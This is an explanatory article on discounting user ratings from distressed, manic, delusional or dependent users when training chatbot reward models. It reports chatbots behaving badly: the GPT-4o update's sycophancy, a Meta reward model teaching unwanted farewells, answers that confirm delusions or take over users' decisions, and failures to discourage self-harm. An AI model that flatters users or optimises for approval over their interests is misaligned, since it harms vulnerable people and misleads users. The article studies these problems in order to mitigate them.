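# Discounting user ratings from conversations that show distress, mania or dependency in chatbot training

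## User ratings in chatbot training and the proposal to discount some of them

Chatbot companies ask users to rate answers. ChatGPT and Claude both offer a thumbs up and a thumbs down for each reply, and their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, may use these ratings to train later versions. A rating takes a second and needs no explanation. Most raters are in an ordinary state of mind, but some are in crisis, manic, convinced of something untrue, or so reliant on the chatbot that it has displaced friends, duties or their own judgment. These users may approve of answers that harm them. If a developer trains on their ratings as it does on everyone else's, the chatbot may give all users more answers of that kind.

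One possible remedy is to detect such conversations and discount their ratings. The developer can either remove a rating from the training data (exclusion) or keep it but give it less weight than an ordinary rating (down-weighting).

### From a click to a reward

When someone rates an answer from Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI may also train on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has opted out of training in general, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The developer therefore has a transcript that a program could search for signs of mania or despair. But Anthropic does not combine a rated conversation with the user's other conversations, so the program could detect a dependency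 that has grown over months only from signs in that one transcript.

The developer then trains a reward model, a model that predicts which answers people approve of. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe this step by step for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Their signal was a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. The team put together a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's answer and a label *y*: 1 if the answer had received a heart, 0 if it had not. They trained a language model to output a probability *p* that a given answer would get a heart, with this penalty for each example:

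−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The penalty is small when the model gives a high probability to answers that got hearts and a low one to answers that did not. Because hearts were rare, the team raised the share of training examples with hearts to 10 percent. Each answer with a heart then had roughly a hundred times as much influence, relative to an answer without one, as it would have had at its natural frequency. A small group of users who react often could therefore have a disproportionately large influence on such a model.

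The reward model can score answers that no user has seen. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt (four, in Meta's case), the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. User approval is normally only one of several rewards. Han and colleagues combined the heart reward with a helpfulness reward and a safety reward, both based on expert annotators' judgments. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the heart reward.

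In a live test, the version with the 0.1 weight drew 9.7 percent more hearts than the version without the heart reward, and the version with the 0.3 weight drew 28 percent more. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4 percent and 16 percent, respectively. Users often give a heart to a friendly farewell, and the chatbot with the 0.3 weight learned to say goodbye more often. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and some of these answers came in conversations that the user had shown no wish to end.

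The extra hearts came especially in role-play, relationship support and companionship. One would expect to find dependent users in these conversations, but Han and colleagues did not examine anyone's mental state.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on user ratings was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of the truth or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

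The update combined several changes, including some related to memory and fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI did not say how much weight it had given the ratings.

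OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old, users preferred the candidate known inside the company as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone tried HH by hand and found it too eager to keep talking and to validate users. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the A/B results.

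The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The rollback did not fully fix the problem. It restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

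In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* says that by August 2025 the company had changed how it uses feedback, but gives no details.

Weighting the long term applies to every user, unlike discounting by mental state. It might still work for mania, because once an episode ends, the person may take a different view of the answers that encouraged it. For dependency it could backfire, because a dependent user comes back every day and may stay satisfied for months. HH did well on daily return, among other measures, and in August OpenAI still counted return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

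Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries attributed the model's flattery to ratings from users in distress. As far as anyone has reported, the people in the A/B tests were a cross-section of ordinary users, and they liked HH. Discounting distressed users' ratings would have left nearly all of that approval in place. The case is good evidence that thumbs ratings can teach a model to flatter, but it does not show whether distressed users contribute disproportionately to that effect.

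### Distress, delusion, mania and dependency

Distress, the broadest of these terms, covers emotional suffering from grief or panic up to a suicidal crisis. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against plain evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a person convinced that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Delusions are often part of psychosis, a wider loss of contact with reality. Mania is a period, typically a week or more, of abnormally high energy and abnormally elevated or irritable mood. The person may sleep little, talk fast, spend freely and feel capable of almost anything, and may develop delusions of special power or importance.

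Dependency here means reliance on the chatbot that displaces other relationships, duties or the user's own judgment. Heavy use alone does not count. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, describes people who asked Claude what to do before virtually every action, even whether to shower or eat first. The study also found above-average thumbs-up rates in conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs or choices.

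OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap somewhat. OpenAI did not say what share of ratings comes from these users. If they rate about as often as other people, their ratings are a very small part of the data.

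Mania is harder to detect than despair, which usually shows in what a user writes. A user in a manic episode may feel excellent, send fluent, happy messages about a new company or a discovery in physics, and sincerely click thumbs up. A program that screens for suffering will miss this conversation, while one that screens for excitement and grand plans will also flag many people who aren't manic. Mania can also make people irritable, so a user may give a thumbs down to a careful answer that suggests a night's sleep.

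It is also harder to say what is wrong with the manic user's rating, because it accurately reports how the answer felt. To justify discounting it, developers have to argue that the person's approval now conflicts with their interest, or with what they would say once the episode had passed. That is a stronger claim than saying that someone clicked carelessly. Yet developers can hardly leave mania out. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated users with various conditions and found that the chatbots behaved most worryingly towards those in psychosis or mania.

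### The proposal as a rule

Discounting needs a classifier, a threshold or probability, and a weight. The distress classifier is a program, usually a language model, that scores the conversation around a rating from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to show distress, mania, delusion or dependency. The developer can flag every conversation that scores above a threshold, or let a rating count for less as the probability rises. The weight, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a discounted rating still counts in training the reward model.

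Suppose a hypothetical threshold of 0.8 and a weight of 0.25. A thumbs up from a conversation that scores 0.9 then counts for a quarter of an ordinary one, while a thumbs up from a conversation that scores 0.7 counts in full. Setting the weight to 0 would exclude ratings from conversations that score above the threshold.

This form leaves some details for the developer to settle, including whether to discount both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or only thumbs-up, and what to remove when excluding a rating. In a data set like Meta's, where an answer without a heart is labeled 0, the developer would have to remove the whole example, because deleting only the heart would turn the user's approval into a mark against the answer.

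The rule also affects only training, so it doesn't help a user during a crisis. It can keep the chatbot from learning a bad response, but it doesn't teach a better one.

### Tahseen's argument about collusion

The closest published statement of the idea is *When AI Colludes*, a May 2026 viewpoint article in JMIR Mental Health by Tahseen, a psychiatrist. It starts from an error that clinicians call collusion, which means accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it against observation, other people's reports or the known pattern of the illness. This can happen even when the patient isn't lying, though some patients have reasons to mislead. A person facing detention under mental health law may play down psychotic symptoms, and a person seeking a controlled drug may exaggerate distress.

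Tahseen applies the idea to AI systems under three conditions: the input comes from a source whose reliability nobody has assessed, the training process rewards agreement with that input, and nothing in the system corroborates it. She thinks the idea fits poorly at the first stage of training, on huge collections of text, where the problem is what the text contains. She thinks it fits much better when developers train on people's preferences and when the chatbot talks with users. A thumbs up from an unknown user, fed straight into a reward model, would meet all three conditions.

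She acknowledges that the comparison is limited because an AI system has no intent and no professional duty to a particular patient, and because the "patient" is millions of unidentified users. Her article is conceptual and reports no experiment.

She asks for a clinical-reliability schema for preference data, a written guide that specifies when labelers should prefer an answer that challenges an apparently distorted account over one that affirms it. The guide would pay particular attention to psychosis, mania, crisis and cases where a person gains something by appearing ill. She wants developers to publish the schema, report how well raters agree when using it, and compare the model's behavior before and after training on the resulting data. She also wants international frameworks for trustworthy AI to make the clinical reliability of such data an explicit criterion.

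Tahseen proposes that people with clinical knowledge assess and annotate the data, rather than that ratings be deleted or given less weight. Suppose a manic user gives a thumbs up to an answer that kindly suggested sleep and a call to a doctor. A discounting rule would give that rating less weight, because it depends on the user's state, not on the quality of the answer. Under Tahseen's schema, a labeler would mark the answer as the better one, and the reward model would learn from it. She describes the clinician's task as "not to disbelieve, but to test the account", and discounting by classifier is closer to disbelieving.

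Her approach is slower and costs more, and clinicians do not always agree. When OpenAI had experts judge whether its model's answers in sensitive conversations were desirable, the experts agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

### What developers have reported doing

Searches of the web, preprints and news found no published account of a laboratory discounting user ratings based on the user's distress. The searches did not cover system cards, the long technical documents that accompany new models, and a company could discount ratings this way without announcing it.

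The detection and training methods that the proposal would combine already exist separately. Anthropic uses a classifier to check Claude conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and bring up a banner with sources of help. It also uses human preference data in training, and it tests new models on troubled conversations that users shared through the feedback button. Its description of these measures does not mention using the classifier to decide which ratings count. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress at the time of the GPT-4o update. By November 2025 it was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

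The closest thing to a trial of this proposal comes from Meta, with discouraging results. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model that Han and colleagues trained sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. They tried filtering out the examples responsible with a light safety classifier, but saw only marginal improvement. They decided against any major filtering and relied on the separate safety reward instead. The parallel is loose, because most users probably dislike refusals, which makes that bias hard to filter out, whereas approval given during a manic episode would come from a small number of conversations.

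Researchers have proposed the same kind of discount for other unreliable raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests excluding or down-weighting annotators whose answers are inconsistent, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a statistical model to estimate how attentive each user is and filter out casual feedback. These methods would not solve the problem here, because a manic or dependent user may read attentively and rate consistently.

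## Whether distressed users' ratings reward harmful answers

The case for discounting these ratings rests on two claims. The first is that users often give good ratings to answers that harm them. The second is that distressed, manic or dependent users do this more than other people, which would make their ratings less reliable. If only the first claim is true, user ratings in general are the problem, and discounting those of a small group will leave most of the problem in place. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Theory and some suggestive survey data support the second, but apparently no published study has tested it directly.

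### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

The best evidence from real ratings comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied 563,612 conversations that Claude users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8 percent a thumbs up. A language model graded each conversation, from none to severe, for three risks: that Claude would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user would let Claude make their moral judgments, and that the user would let Claude make or script their personal decisions. The risk to beliefs counted as moderate if, say, Claude validated a questionable belief, and as severe if it confirmed a delusion or fabricated information.

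For each of the three risks, conversations graded moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than the data set as a whole. The pattern held across subject areas, so it isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than help with code. The paper's text gives the direction of the differences but not their size.

The team also looked for signs that a risk had come true. The thumbs-up rate was again above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below it when they appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs. A separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations includes examples of such cases. Users who had come to believe in a conspiracy wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some went on to end relationships or prepare public announcements. Users who had sent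 a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude wrote "I regretted it instantly".

This split is the study's most useful result for the proposal. People who regret what they did can express that in a rating, but those who have come to believe something false have no reason to give a low one, and most of those in the separate sample went on believing it. A developer therefore can't rely on users to correct their ratings later in the cases that look most like psychosis or mania.

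But the split partly reflects how the researchers found the cases. They often identified distorted actions by the user's regret, and users who regret following advice tend to click thumbs down. They identified adopted beliefs by signs of conviction, often mixed with thanks, which tend to come with a thumbs up. Someone who followed bad advice, suffered for it and never came back to complain would not appear in either group.

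### Other reasons for the higher ratings

A thumbs up in these data does not show that the user preferred a harmful answer to a better one, because there was no other answer to compare it with. The researchers also graded the whole conversation up to the rated message. A user may have given a thumbs up to a good final answer when the risky part came fifty messages earlier. Anthropic also notes in its summary of the study that people are more likely to leave a rating when a conversation stands out as very good or very bad.

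Timing could also explain why risky conversations were rated above the baseline. The thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from 72.8 percent in December 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025. Risky conversations became more common over the same period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were generally higher, but Sharma and colleagues compared them with a baseline that pools all the months.

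Suppose risky conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onward as before, and users rated them exactly like other conversations from the same month. A rough calculation puts their thumbs-up rate at about 80.7 percent, 0.9 points above the baseline. Timing alone could not produce a gap of more than about 4 points, because no month's rate exceeded 83.7 percent. Timing could therefore explain a gap of about a point in the study, but could not fully explain a large one.

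Sharma and colleagues offer weak further evidence that users like such conversations. Over about 14 months, mental health conversations tended to make up a larger share of the ratings in months when more of them were risky, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. But two quantities that both rise steadily for a year will correlate strongly whatever the cause, and the researchers say they cannot rule out other explanations.

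None of this refutes the first claim, which controlled experiments support independently. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The classifiers also graded how vulnerable, attached or dependent each user seemed, and in the sample of ordinary conversations, risky conversations were more common when the user seemed more vulnerable. But the comparison of thumbs-up rates doesn't separate vulnerable users from the rest.

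Vulnerable users have more risky conversations, and risky conversations get more thumbs up, but these findings don't show that vulnerable users are the ones rewarding bad answers. Everyone might like validation equally, and vulnerable users might receive more of it because they bring up subjects that invite it. That would produce both findings, and a vulnerable user's thumbs up would still be as reliable as anyone else's. Anthropic has graded vulnerability in the same half a million conversations that users rated, so it could at least check whether vulnerable users rate risky conversations differently from other users.

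### A preference model on 360 difficult prompts

Raw ratings affect a chatbot only through the reward model, which developers usually train on several kinds of data. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a finished reward model, which they call a preference model. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had learned to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending in a user message that invited a bad answer, for example by asking for a dubious claim to be confirmed or pleading to be told what to do. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each conversation ten times with instructions to validate the user and give firm directions. The team kept the 360 conversations that drew the most "disempowering" answers, which confirm a distorted belief or take over the user's judgment or decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers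 to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering.

The test used best-of-*N* sampling. From *N* answers to the same prompt, the researchers kept the one that the preference model scored highest. A larger *N* selects more strongly for answers the preference model scores highly, so this procedure can substitute for training a chatbot on that model and takes less compute.

Two artificial preference models gave the highest and lowest possible rates of disempowering answers. One always picked a disempowering answer if there was one, and the other picked one only if there was no alternative. If each of *N* answers is independently disempowering with probability *p*, the first model picks a disempowering answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* and the second with probability *p*^*N*. With *p* = 0.5 and *N* = 4, these probabilities are 94 percent and 6 percent. Under the standard preference model,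 the rate of disempowering answers stayed close to its starting value, however many answers there were to choose from.

This result is better than the raw ratings would suggest, because the rate should have risen with *N* if the preference model had simply learned the pattern in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One might also have hoped that a model trained to favor harmless answers would lower the rate, but it did not. The implications for discounting are hard to interpret because Sharma and colleagues do not break down the preference model's training data. Other data may have outweighed the users' ratings, or the ratings may have played little part in the training.

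The label "disempowering" also covers answers that few people would call harmful. In one published example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". The preference model gave 0.84 to an answer that told the user to stop working, eat something at once and then do 45 minutes on the report, and −0.14 to an answer with nearly the same advice that handed the decision back at the end. The first answer has no obvious fault, and a tired, hungry person may well be better off with it. The preference model could score answers that support delusions low and firm practical advice high, and the main result would not show this because it pools all 360 prompts. The grader also sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference between them.

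### Ordinary users like validation too

Experiments can supply the comparison that real ratings lack, because the researcher decides which answer each person sees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set, three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and the chatbot either endorsed or condemned what they had done.

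Participants, who showed no particular sign of crisis, rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the two experiments with a reported percentage, they were also 13 percent more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Yet the sycophantic replies made them more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

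The team checked whether some kinds of people liked sycophantic replies more than others and found no trait that made a significant difference. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) listed the traits in an earlier preprint of the work: demographics, experience with AI, attitudes toward it and the Big Five personality traits. One of the five is neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and low mood, so the experiments included a weak test of the second claim, and the result did not support it. Only ten questions covered all five personality traits, and the team did not measure depression, delusions or mania.

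These experiments may also overstate the appeal of validation, because the alternative was unpleasant. The comparison chatbot in the third experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A grounding answer, which responds with care but doesn't confirm an unfounded belief, would be much easier to like.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots in turn. One agreed with the user, one laid out several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged the user's reasoning. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best,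 but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Ordinary users as a group clearly preferred validation, but 45.4 percent chose one of the other two options. Distressed users could therefore choose validation more often than ordinary users do.

Users can also come to believe something false without reasoning badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a user who updates beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability. In simulations, even this user could become confident of something false after long exposure to a sycophantic chatbot. Neither barring the chatbot from making false statements nor warning the user that it might be sycophantic removed the effect. The model doesn't include ratings, but it counts against the idea that only a separate kind of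 person has delusional conversations.

### Whether mental state changes the preference

There are good theoretical reasons to expect distressed users' ratings to reward harmful answers. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) note that people with psychosis tend to form overconfident beliefs on little evidence, which could make a chatbot's agreement unusually persuasive. People who fear rejection may find a companion that never rejects them especially appealing. Isolated people have fewer friends to tell them that an idea is odd. Two members of the team had seen patients with emerging psychosis and mania in British clinics whose chatbot use seemed to follow this pattern.

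Dohnány and colleagues' own evidence is a simulation in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Over 300 short conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This gives some evidence of how chatbots respond to paranoid messages, but a language model playing a patient doesn't show how a real patient would rate the replies. They also explain the sycophancy that comes from training on ratings by biases that nearly everyone has, such as liking information that supports what one already thinks.

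*How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, a survey report from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, comes closest to direct support for the idea that distressed users' ratings reward harmful answers. Respondents who were more prone to delusional ideas were more likely to turn to AI to validate beliefs that people around them had dismissed. The correlation was moderate, at 0.37, which means delusional thinking is associated with about 14 percent of the variation in this behavior. This is in the direction that would support discounting these ratings, but seeking validation is not the same as rating it highly. Someone who seeks it and doesn't get it might give an angry thumbs down, or might be grateful for a tactful answer.

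Research on loneliness and attachment mostly concerns how much people use chatbots and how comfortable they find them. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) surveyed 361 people and found that lonelier people and those more anxious about their relationships were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans. The link with loneliness held only among respondents aged 18 to 24. People might find a chatbot easier because it flatters them, or just because it is available at any hour. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of such studies, describes similar links between heavy or problematic use and loneliness, depressive symptoms and low self-esteem. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether distress led to the chatbot use or followed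 from it.

Behavior in long conversations fits the theory a little better. In *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to last longer when the chatbot endorsed a user's delusion. This pattern may not be specific to users with delusions, since Cheng and colleagues' ordinary participants also wanted to return to the chatbot that agreed with them. Finding out would require the same figure for users without delusions.

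One more null result counts against the second claim. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues measured how strongly participants were drawn to the chatbot for personal advice compared with friends and family. A sycophantic chatbot narrowed this gap more than a neutral one did, and the effect was about the same for people with strong and weak social networks. Weak social ties are a rough stand-in for loneliness. The team did not test for this difference among the 500 people who chose between chatbots, and a general sample will contain very few people in a manic or psychotic episode.

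It is also unclear how often validation is the wrong answer for someone in distress. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of forum posts about ChatGPT, some users describe validation as healing for people with depression or trauma, while others worry that it worsens isolation. If a depressed person thinks they are worthless and a chatbot tells them they are not, the answer contradicts their belief and comforts them, so their thumbs up would be good data. The argument that ratings are unreliable is much stronger for mania and delusion, where the pleasant answer tends to be the harmful one, than for sadness or grief.

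### How much of the bias distressed users could account for

Even if distressed users do prefer validation more strongly, they may contribute little to the overall push toward it, because there are few of them. Let *s* be their share of all ratings and *k* how many times stronger their preference for validating answers is than other people's. If both groups see such answers equally often, the distressed users' share of the total push is

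*sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*)

Nobody has measured *k*, so the table below tries three values.

| Share of ratings from distressed users (*s*) | Equal preference (*k* = 1) | Three times as strong (*k* = 3) | Ten times as strong (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 4% | 4% | 11% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

The first row uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and assumes that these users rate as often as others. At that share, excluding all their ratings would remove less than 1 percent of the push, even if their preference were ten times as strong.

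The second row is closer to a broad definition of distress. By November 2025, about 4 percent of the rated Claude conversations showed moderate vulnerability, which includes acute distress and major upheaval in a person's life. In ordinary Claude traffic a month later, the figure was about 1.8 percent. Sharma and colleagues caution against comparing such levels directly, but the difference suggests that vulnerable users may be overrepresented among those who rate. Even if their preference were three times as strong as other users', they would account for only about a ninth of the push, and the rest would come from people a distress classifier isn't meant to flag.

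The proposal is most likely to work in the case shown in the third row. A reward model scores an answer based on the conversation before it, and some kinds of conversation come almost entirely from distressed users. For example, few users in an ordinary state of mind tell a chatbot that their neighbors are sending them coded messages through the television. In these conversations, distressed users could supply half or nearly all of the ratings, and their approval could largely determine what the reward model learns, even when *k* is 1.

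If *k* were 1, though, the problem would be the harm the answer does rather than a fault in the rater. Anyone might enjoy being agreed with, but agreement does far more damage to a person who is losing touch with reality than to one who is arguing with a roommate. A developer would then have more reason to check the chatbot's answer, as Tahseen's clinical labelers would, than to give the user's rating less weight.

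## Detecting distress, mania and dependency, and how often detectors err

A developer has to find distressed users' ratings among millions of ordinary ones before discounting them. The best-documented detector that could do this is the one Sharma and colleagues built to grade Claude conversations. They used it for research and have not described using it to decide which ratings count, but a distress classifier made for that purpose would probably work in much the same way.

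### A cheap screen, a written scale and a cutoff

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first reads each conversation and discards those with almost no bearing on the user's beliefs, judgment or state of mind, such as purely technical work. Of about 1.5 million ordinary conversations, this screen kept 110,233, or 7.35 percent. A stronger and more expensive model, Claude Opus 4.5, then grades each remaining conversation on several scales. For each scale it follows a written schema that contains definitions, sample cases and a list of common mistakes. Two of the scales bear directly on the proposal:

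| Grade | Vulnerability | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stable, with adequate support and manageable stress | The chatbot is one resource among many, and the user functions normally without it |
| Mild | Some stress, but the user copes well | Habitual checking or some discomfort without the chatbot |
| Moderate | Acute distress, major upheaval or impaired decision-making | Difficulty functioning without the chatbot, and distress when it is unavailable |
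| Severe | Acute crisis, danger or severely impaired judgment | Inability to function without the chatbot, with other support gone |

Under its instructions, Opus has to base its grade on what the user says and does, and should not read distress into typos, intimate subjects or heavy use. It grades dependency mainly by what happens when the chatbot is unavailable. Someone who consults Claude all day but copes without it should get "none". On the vulnerability scale, good support from friends or a doctor lowers the grade and several problems at once raise it. Being under 18 usually raises it by one level.

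The developer then has to choose a cutoff. Opus rated vulnerability as severe in about 1 in 300 ordinary conversations. A rule that also covered moderate cases would flag more.

Neither scale is well suited to detecting a manic user who feels excellent. On the vulnerability scale, Opus looks for signs of overwhelm, crisis or inability to cope. Three of the four sample cases at the severe level describe open misery, and the fourth describes a user with an eating disorder who feels "amazing".

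### How well the grades match human judgment

To check the grades, one person labeled 50 English-language conversations on all seven of the study's scales. Opus gave the same grade 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The second figure means less than it seems to, because on a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human except when the human chose "severe." If the cutoff for discounting is "moderate," a one-level error can also decide whether a rating counts in full.

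Sharma and colleagues included many conversations that looked severe, because a random sample of 50 would have contained almost none. The test therefore can't show how often Opus wrongly flags people in ordinary traffic, and it is also far too small to do so. Even if a detector flagged none of 50 conversations without the condition, its true rate of false flags could be as high as 6 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a developer would need about 3,000 such conversations with no false flags.

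The team tested the screen on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the kind at issue here. The screen discarded 78 percent of them, including 12 percent of those that Opus would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. It therefore keeps almost 90 percent of the conversations that Opus would consider relevant. If Opus caught 90 percent of the true cases that reached it, the two steps together would catch about 80 percent.

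Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, tested a detector that judges single messages. They had the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, totaling 391,562 messages. A language model read each message along with the three before it and scored the message from 0 to 10 for each of 28 signs, such as suicidal thoughts in a user's message or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. A score of at least 7 or 9, depending on the sign, counted as a flag.

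The researchers then judged 280 randomly chosen messages themselves, each for one sign. The model had flagged 49 of them, and a majority of the researchers agreed with 19 of those flags. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, was 39 percent. Its recall, the share of real cases that it flags, was 76 percent, because it missed 6 of 25. Its precision was higher for some of the gravest signs. Two researchers checked every flag for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69 of 81. For violent thoughts, they confirmed 82 of 133.

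Because of the false flags, Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review. Automatic discounting would instead make a decision about each rating without human review. The errors probably aren't random, so they may not cancel out even though a reward model learns from averages.

People don't agree very well on these judgments either. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports a precision of 67 percent and a recall of 80 percent for detecting delusions in users' messages, measured against the majority view of three human raters. Agreement among the raters was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three figures match the results for a set of 20 messages in Moore and colleagues' paper, so they appear to rest on that small sample. The 71 to 77 percent agreement that OpenAI reported among its clinicians was about the chatbot's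 answers, not the users' states.

### Messages, conversations and weeks

How common these conditions appear depends on what the developer counts. OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 give two figures for each:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

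The share of messages is three to seven times lower than the share of users, presumably because a user in an episode also sends many messages that show no sign of it. The suicide figures are not quite comparable, since the message figure also includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan.

OpenAI warned that all these estimates could change materially as its methods improved. Georgetown Law (2025) criticized the company for not describing in detail how it identified the conversations and for not committing to regular updates. OpenAI described further work on sensitive conversations in May 2026 but gave no new prevalence figures.

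A user's state of mind is hard to judge from a single message. "I haven't slept, but it all finally fits together" could come from someone in a manic episode or from a student finishing a thesis. This is a problem because a rating usually belongs to one answer, so a developer might judge only the messages around it.

A detector can learn more from a whole conversation than from part of one. In the 810 simulated conversations in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, the chatbots' behavior became more worrying as the exchange went on. Some conversations escalated immediately and others gradually, while in a third group the risk rose and then fell. A detector that read only the end of a conversation from the third group might miss the earlier risk.

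Chatbots can also behave differently when given more of the earlier conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 30 percent of the time, and 41 percent of the time when 350 more of the earlier messages were included. Some of the answers that are most important to detect therefore come late in long conversations, where a detector that reads only a few messages covers the smallest share of the history.

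Dependency and mania have to be judged over an even longer period. Asking a chatbot what to have for lunch is ordinary, but asking it before every meal for two months may be a sign of dependency. The habit is visible in a single conversation only if the user mentions it, and many users never will.

Mania is a change from how a person normally is, so one transcript may not be enough to tell it apart from lifelong exuberance. The times of messages would help, since someone who writes at four in the morning for six nights running is probably sleeping badly, but a night nurse might show the same pattern. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, who include psychiatrists and other researchers, describes users who drift into delusions or crisis over days or weeks. It also points out that compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other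 people can do harm even when nothing in the text looks unsafe.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters for a detector because a mistaken note could affect its results for every later conversation while ChatGPT keeps the note.

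The summaries help ChatGPT answer more safely, and OpenAI does not describe using them to sort ratings. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not mania or dependency, which most need to be tracked over time.
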